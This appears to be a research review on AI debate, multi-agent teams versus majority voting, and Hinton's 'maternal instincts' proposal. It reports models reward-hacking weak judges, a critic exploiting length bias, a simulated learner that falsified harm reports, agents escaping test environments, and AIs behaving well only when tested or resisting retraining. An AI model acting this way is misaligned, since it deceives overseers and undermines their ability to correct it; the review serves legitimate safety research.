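Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt that lying will stay harder than refuting a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. When people were unsure of the answer, the models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. People talked with one AI and heard no opponent, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. The results show why a judge might need to hear an opponent, but they don't show that the opponent would win.

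### Taking the courtroom apart

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed parts of a debate to see which ones mattered. One AI solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker AI, which saw the whole problem, judged whether the solution was right.

Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge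 that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning an AI debate can check both conditions beforehand.

They then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and one criticism of it. The verdicts were just as accurate, so the back-and-forth argument that most people probably picture when they compare an AI system to a court had no measurable benefit here. The useful part was an independent critic who was free to agree, which is more like a scientific referee than an opposing lawyer.

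All these experiments used models that had already been trained, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer.

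Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long. A rebuttal round did help in this experiment, by making up for a weaker judge, so rebuttals may be useful in training even if they add nothing to the verdicts of finished models.

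In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured longer objections. The researchers had to cap their length, and caps of up to 150 words worked. They report that the critic in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also exploited the judge with spurious objections. Many courts limit the length of written arguments too. A designer who copies a court's roles but not its less memorable rules of procedure may lose the rules that keep the stronger speaker from winning every case.

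### Discussion compared with voting

Researchers also use "debate" for an arrangement that resembles a committee. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no judge. Such groups often do better than a single model, but the discussion may not be the reason.

A vote can produce the same improvement without any discussion. If five members are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least three are right is

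10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

so the group gains eight points before anyone has spoken. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the gain. If ρ is the correlation between members, n votes are worth only

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, five votes are worth 1.7, and no number of votes is worth more than 2.

Comparing a single model with a committee of models that discusses and then votes can't show what the discussion added, because any gain could come from the vote. The committee should instead be compared with a vote held without discussion, using as many answers as the committee wrote. For three members discussing over three rounds, that means a vote among nine answers.

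*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) used seven sets of questions to compare nine forms of discussion with a vote. With one small model, a single copy answered an average of 72.1% of questions correctly, the best form of discussion 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With another, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote used only the five answers given before the discussion, so it also took much less computation. Discussion scored higher than the vote on some sets, such as commonsense questions.

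They also explained this mathematically. Suppose each member's belief is an urn of ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. A member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, then adds a matching ball for each answer it sees. If it sees five answers from members with the same belief, three will be right on average. Nine of its 15 balls then stand for the right answer, which is still 60%. A member may move towards the right answer or away from it, but its expected belief stays the same.

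The calculation can't prove that discussion is useless, because it assumes that members only count answers, and the purpose of discussion is to weigh the reasons for them. But the average accuracy of real models barely changed from round to round, so the assumption seems to describe these models fairly well. Choi and colleagues also changed the discussion so that any member who reached the right answer kept it. Accuracy rose to about 83% with the first model, so discussion could greatly help models that recognise a good argument.

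Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched the number of answers across 23 fairly small models.

| Questions | One answer | Three members, three rounds | Vote of nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

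The discussions used 3.4 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) because members had to read one another's answers. They corrected more errors than they introduced, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Committees of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for committees of identical copies, but still finished about a point behind a vote among the same models. Discussion had seemed 1.8 points worse than voting until the researchers noticed that long transcripts exceeded the length the models could read.

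The cost of reading explains part of the result. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, calculated the room that each member has left for its own reasoning as

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where W is the total number of tokens available, q the length of the question, n the number of members, m the length of each message and c a small overhead. If W is 2,000, q is 200, m is 300 and the overhead is negligible, a member that reads nothing has 1,800 tokens to think with, but one that reads four messages has only 600. Voting did at least as well as discussion in 93% of 980 comparisons. The difference nearly disappeared when the models had plenty of room, so discussion may look better as computing gets cheaper.

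In some papers, however, discussion does slightly better than voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for discussion and 86.7% for voting on a task in which models infer unstated features of products, with ten model calls for each method. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also finds a slight advantage for discussion on average. Neither result is strong evidence that discussion makes groups of models perform better.

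Conformity is one reason discussion can fail. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that members of some groups adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues found something similar in juries of AI judges. In juries of three identical models, jurors who alone were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for jurors who alone were wrong. In juries of different models, lone jurors gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member juries from 58% to 64%, although the researchers did not test whether a vote by the same jurors would have done as well.

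Majority voting also helped the human jurors, raising accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Discussing the verdict with other people afterwards barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The benefit came from having several jurors, not from the deliberation that people admire in juries.

### Agents arranged like a company

Some designers give agents job titles and managers. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes that studies of how firms grow "provide recipes for understanding agent scaling". But firms divide work partly because no employee can know or do everything, and copies of one model all have the same knowledge and skills.

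*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) turns this doubt into a short proof. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team would pass around instead. The messages come from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal single agent should therefore do at least as well as a team. Real agents are not ideal, however, and one that has a thousand pages in front of it may miss what a colleague with only ten would notice. A team can also collect information that a single agent would have had no time to find.

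The best-known study of how such teams fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they examined more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven systems, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from each group: unclear roles and instructions, agents that misunderstand one another or pursue conflicting goals, and inadequate checking of the result.

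Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". This is an argument from human firms. If it is right, better organisation should fix the failures, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not sufficient when the researchers tried them. We also can't tell from records of failed teams whether a single agent would have succeeded.

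Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same tools and instructions for each task and the same total number of steps for teams and single agents. They tested four kinds of team: one with a manager, one whose members talked directly to one another, one with both features, and one whose members worked separately.

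| Task | One agent succeeded | Best team succeeded | Change from one agent, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The task feature that mattered most was whether the work could be divided into parts that agents could do at the same time. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, making a wall took three steps that had to be done in order. A team with a manager assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already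 see, and used up its budget on messages.

Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain. Coordination overhead hurt teams more on tasks that needed many tools.

These patterns are useful but rough. The full statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only 37.3% of the variation in performance. A simpler version, using little more than the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%. The study's claim that teams working separately multiply errors 17-fold comes from an estimate of extra work in the agents' records. Teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. A program joined the separate workers' outputs together without a vote, so the study doesn't show how agents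 organised like a company compare with a simple majority vote.

### Very large teams

Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied larger groups building applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than it saved. Token use does not measure how good the applications were.

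Much larger teams solved some very hard problems in 2026. Their success may not be due to how they were organised, because a large team also does a lot of computing, and computing alone can achieve a lot when a reliable check exists. Suppose each agent has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem, and a computer can verify any proof. Only one agent needs to succeed, so if their attempts are independent, 1,000 agents that never communicate have a 63% chance of finding a proof, and 3,000 have a 95% chance.

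Organisation could matter far more for problems that can be split into steps and checked at each one. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and an agent has a one in ten chance of finding each. A single attempt at the whole proof would succeed about once in 10 billion tries. If agents share each step as soon as the computer has verified it, they need about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Teams had an advantage in financial analysis because that task could also be split into parts, but here verification also stops errors from spreading.

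A team's success does not show which kind of problem it had. Its developers could find out by running the same model in three ways, with the same amount of computing each time: as separate attempts, with a shared list of verified results, and with that list plus the managers and job titles. Any gain from the first to the second would measure the value of sharing, and only a further gain in the third would support the comparison with a company.

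## A current proposal put through the tests: AI with maternal instincts

Although developers can rerun a team of AI agents without its managers to see what changes, they cannot run such a test on a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) before it exists. Forecasts of how it would treat people therefore rely heavily on comparisons. One of the best known comparisons comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

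In August 2025 Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that companies would not be able to keep a superintelligent AI submissive, because it would find ways around their controls. He suggested giving it "maternal instincts" instead. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton's reason was that "a mother being controlled by her baby" is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton added that he didn't know how to do this technically.

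He gave a fuller version that winter in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said evolution had shaped mothers extensively, so that they can't bear to hear their baby cry, get a hormonal reward for being kind to it, and really do care about it. An AI built this way could rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it "won't want to", just as most mothers would refuse to have their instincts switched off. If one AI mother turned on people, he said, the others would restrain it.

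Hinton kept returning to the idea in 2026. In Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He raised the idea again in August, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who called those agents amoral rather than evil and also wanted AI to care about humanity.

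The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs an AI alignment company, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. TechCentral.ie called the metaphor sexist and complained that it appeals to emotion instead of offering engineering. The second complaint has some merit. The phrase "a system that values people's welfare above its own survival" would describe the same goal without giving the impression that we already know how to reach it.

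### Two predictions in one comparison

| | Mother and baby | AI and people | What the feature contributes in mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared features** | | | |
| Carer is more capable | Yes | Expected | Makes protection possible, but also harm |
| Carer values the other's welfare | Usually | The designers' aim | Motivates protection |
| **Known differences** | | | |
| Origin of care | Natural selection | Training by companies | Favours care that helps offspring survive |
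| Genes in common | Half | None | Lets genes for care spread |
| Hormones | Yes | No | Prepare the mother to respond |
| Dependants | A few | Billions | Limits conflicts between them |
| Duration | Mostly until independence | Indefinite | Frees the mother for later offspring |
| **Open feature** | | | |
| Keeps caring when able to stop | Usually | Unknown | Protects the baby when care is costly |
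| **Projected property** | | | |
| The weaker party stays safe | Usually | *Inferred* | |

The second row is unusual because nobody has built the important shared feature, whereas in most arguments from a successful system the new design already has the features it is said to share. Hinton predicts both that people would be safe with an AI that cared about them as mothers care about babies and that developers can produce such an AI. Mothers are decent evidence for the first prediction but very little evidence about the second.

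Even the first depends on what "controlled by her baby" means. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't choose its own bedtime, diet or doctor. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against what someone wants now for that person's good. Good care also builds people's ability to run their own lives, while a distorted kind makes them passive. So the comparison supports a forecast that people would survive and be looked after, but not that they would stay in charge. This is roughly Li's objection, and Hinton accepts that people would no longer be the boss.

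A forum post, *How evolution succeeds and fails at value alignment*, adds that an AI could learn the intended values perfectly and still draw conclusions from them that its makers never anticipated. An AI that loved people might, for instance, forbid them to climb mountains.

### What makes mammals care

Evolutionary biologists explain parental care with a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

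r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses in reproduction, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For a mother and child r is 1/2, so care that costs her one future offspring pays off if it gains the child more than two. An AI has no genes in common with people. With r at 0, no benefit is large enough.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives a condition of similar form for AI systems that replicate. Helping people reduces an aligned system's replication by c, and people's targeted support increases it by rB. Selection favours full alignment when rB ≥ c, and never favours any alignment if people support helpful and selfish systems equally. The result is hopeful, but the mechanism is closer to trade than to motherhood. A baby doesn't have to give anything in return for its milk, and people may have little to offer an AI that can do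 everything better than they can.

Hinton has noticed that competition currently selects for the wrong traits in AI. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a talk in which he said that companies racing to make the smartest AI would end up with "things that aren't nice beings towards us". Developers can train for kindness directly, as breeders have done with dogs. But an AI, unlike a dog, may know what its trainers are looking for.

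The lack of hormones is probably one of the smaller flaws in the comparison. Blood from a rat that has just given birth can make a virgin rat start caring for pups within about a day. But the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed in 1967 that virgin females and even males begin to fetch and lick pups after living with them for several days, including animals whose ovaries or pituitary glands he had removed. Human fathers and adoptive parents also care for children without having been pregnant. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports the related criticism that bonding is often learned and varies after birth. That makes "instinct" a less accurate word, but it helps Hinton's case, because developers can give an AI experience but not a pregnancy. However, selection had already prepared the rats' brains for parenting, and nobody knows which parts of that preparation an AI would need, so we have no determination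 rule for care.

Infant cues are easier to copy, but copying them may be a mistake because they can be faked. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers, and the foster parents bring it as much food as they would a brood, even though it has pushed their own eggs out. Anyone who could imitate a cry for help could manipulate an AI that responded to such cries.

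Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, found a similar weakness in a small simulated world where people ask for water. A "mother" program taught a learner which actions were acceptable, and then left. The learner later gained a new action, hiding, which earned a high reward and falsified the report of how people were doing. A version of the learner that judged actions by these reports learned to hide almost all the time. It caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported harm was zero. A version that judged actions by people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable level of harm. In a world this simple, the programmer can define everyone's condition exactly, which would be the hardest part to do for real people.

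### Mothers who fail

Another weakness in Hinton's comparison is that mothers sometimes fail to care for their children, so an AI with similar instincts might also fail to care for people. In 2013, Marije Stoltenborgh and colleagues combined surveys from many countries and estimated that about 16% of people had suffered physical neglect as children and 18% emotional neglect. These figures cover fathers as well as mothers, and most of the neglected children survived, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of catastrophe. They do show that mothers usually, but not always, care for their babies.

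The selection that produces maternal care also produces some of its failures. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has described how mothers in many societies abandoned newborns when food or help was short, which could save an older child. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why mother and child should disagree over how she divides her help. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her moving help from one child to a sibling as soon as the sibling would gain more from it. The child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so it should resist until the sibling would gain twice as much. An AI with billions of dependants would constantly have to choose which of them to help, and maternal feeling doesn't settle such choices.

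Hinton says that if one AI mother turned bad, the good ones would restrain it. Suppose there are ten systems and each has a 1% chance of turning against people. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, but the chance that most of them do is negligible. So the plan might work if nine systems can stop one, but not if all ten are copies of the same model and fail together.

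### Other relationships between the strong and the weak

Hinton looked for and found a case in which the less intelligent party does well, but a forecaster would also want to know about other cases of unequal intelligence. The most obvious is how people treat animals. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use it as their model for superintelligence and note that the same people love their pets, eat livestock and experiment on mice. Hinton also uses less reassuring comparisons himself. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that at a science festival in October he said people give chickens no rights because they consider themselves more intelligent, and that he repeated his earlier comparison of AI to a tiger cub.

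A supporter can reply that concern for the weak began with maternal care. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) traces morality to mammals' care for their young, which widened to include mates, relatives and whole groups. That makes it more plausible that care could extend to beings unlike the carer. But the widening has been slow and uneven, and it still mostly excludes some animals, such as chickens.

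Taken together, these relationships don't suggest that intelligent beings usually look after less intelligent ones. The mother is a counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence always leads to exploitation. But her example doesn't show which training method would produce care in an AI, just as the brain didn't show early researchers which neural network would think.

### Would it want to keep caring?

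The claim that an AI "won't want to" drop its care can be supported without the analogy to mothers. An agent that cares about people, and can foresee that it would harm them if it stopped caring, has a reason not to stop. This argument is sound, but it applies to any goal, so an AI whose care was slightly wrong would have the same reason to protect its mistake from correction.

Care could also wear away without anyone choosing to remove it. In another of Balogh's tests, further training deliberately made harmful and harmless actions look alike to the network. Without protection, the part that decided which actions were allowed stopped working in all three runs. In two it forbade every action in some situations, and in the third it let harmful speech through. A rule that rejected any update incompatible with the required judgements prevented this, and all 270 test conversations ended without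 a harmful word. This is good evidence that care can be protected from outside, though only in a tiny world. Hinton predicts that a learner would choose to keep the protection, but Balogh has no general result on that.

### An experiment on present models

Training a model to sound caring is easy, but a model that sounds caring may not keep its users safe, so a useful experiment has to test for care separately from tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer versions of the same answers. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Two of the models, retrained on the same conversations in a cold style, did about as well as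 the originals or better, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the errors.

Researchers could test the differing predictions by training three copies of one model. They would train one on conversations scored by what happened to someone who depended on the model, one on the same conversations rewritten in a warm style, and one on ordinary tasks of equal length. Bouneffouf and colleagues suggest a suitable setting, a simulated household in which a capable robot earns rewards only for running the home well and lives with weaker machines that get stuck or need charging.

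| Change to the setting | If care has carried over | If only the manner has |
|---|---|---|
| Helping costs more reward | Helps well beyond the point where the ordinary model stops | Stops at about the same point |
| A machine is in trouble but silent, or calls but is fine | Responds to its condition | Responds to the call |
| Model may approve retraining that removes its care | Objects more often than the ordinary model | Objects about as often |
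| Model believes nobody is watching | Helps as before | Helps less |

Developers should have mixed feelings about a success in the third row, since they may have good reasons to retrain the model. The best result would be a model that states its objection and then allows the retraining.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If researchers found a representation of concern for others in the robot, they could run an ablation, suppressing it to see whether the robot still helped. They could also vary how much weaker the other machines are. If help declined steadily as the gap widened, that would count against forecasting the same help from a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the people it was meant to care for.

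The fourth row is the hardest to test. Hinton worries that an AI that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model cares, and that a caring model passes the tests 95% of the time. If an uncaring model can recognise the tests and passes 80% of the time, a pass raises the 20% to only 23%. If it can't recognise them and passes 10% of the time, a pass raises the 20% to 70%. Tests that models can't recognise would therefore improve this forecast more than any further resemblance between the AI and a mother.

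No such result exists yet, so the maternal comparison should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely a particular AI is to be safe. But the idea deserves more research than it has had, because it concerns what an AI wants, which matters more as controls get weaker, and the early experiments are cheap. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he replied "Not really," according to Balogh.
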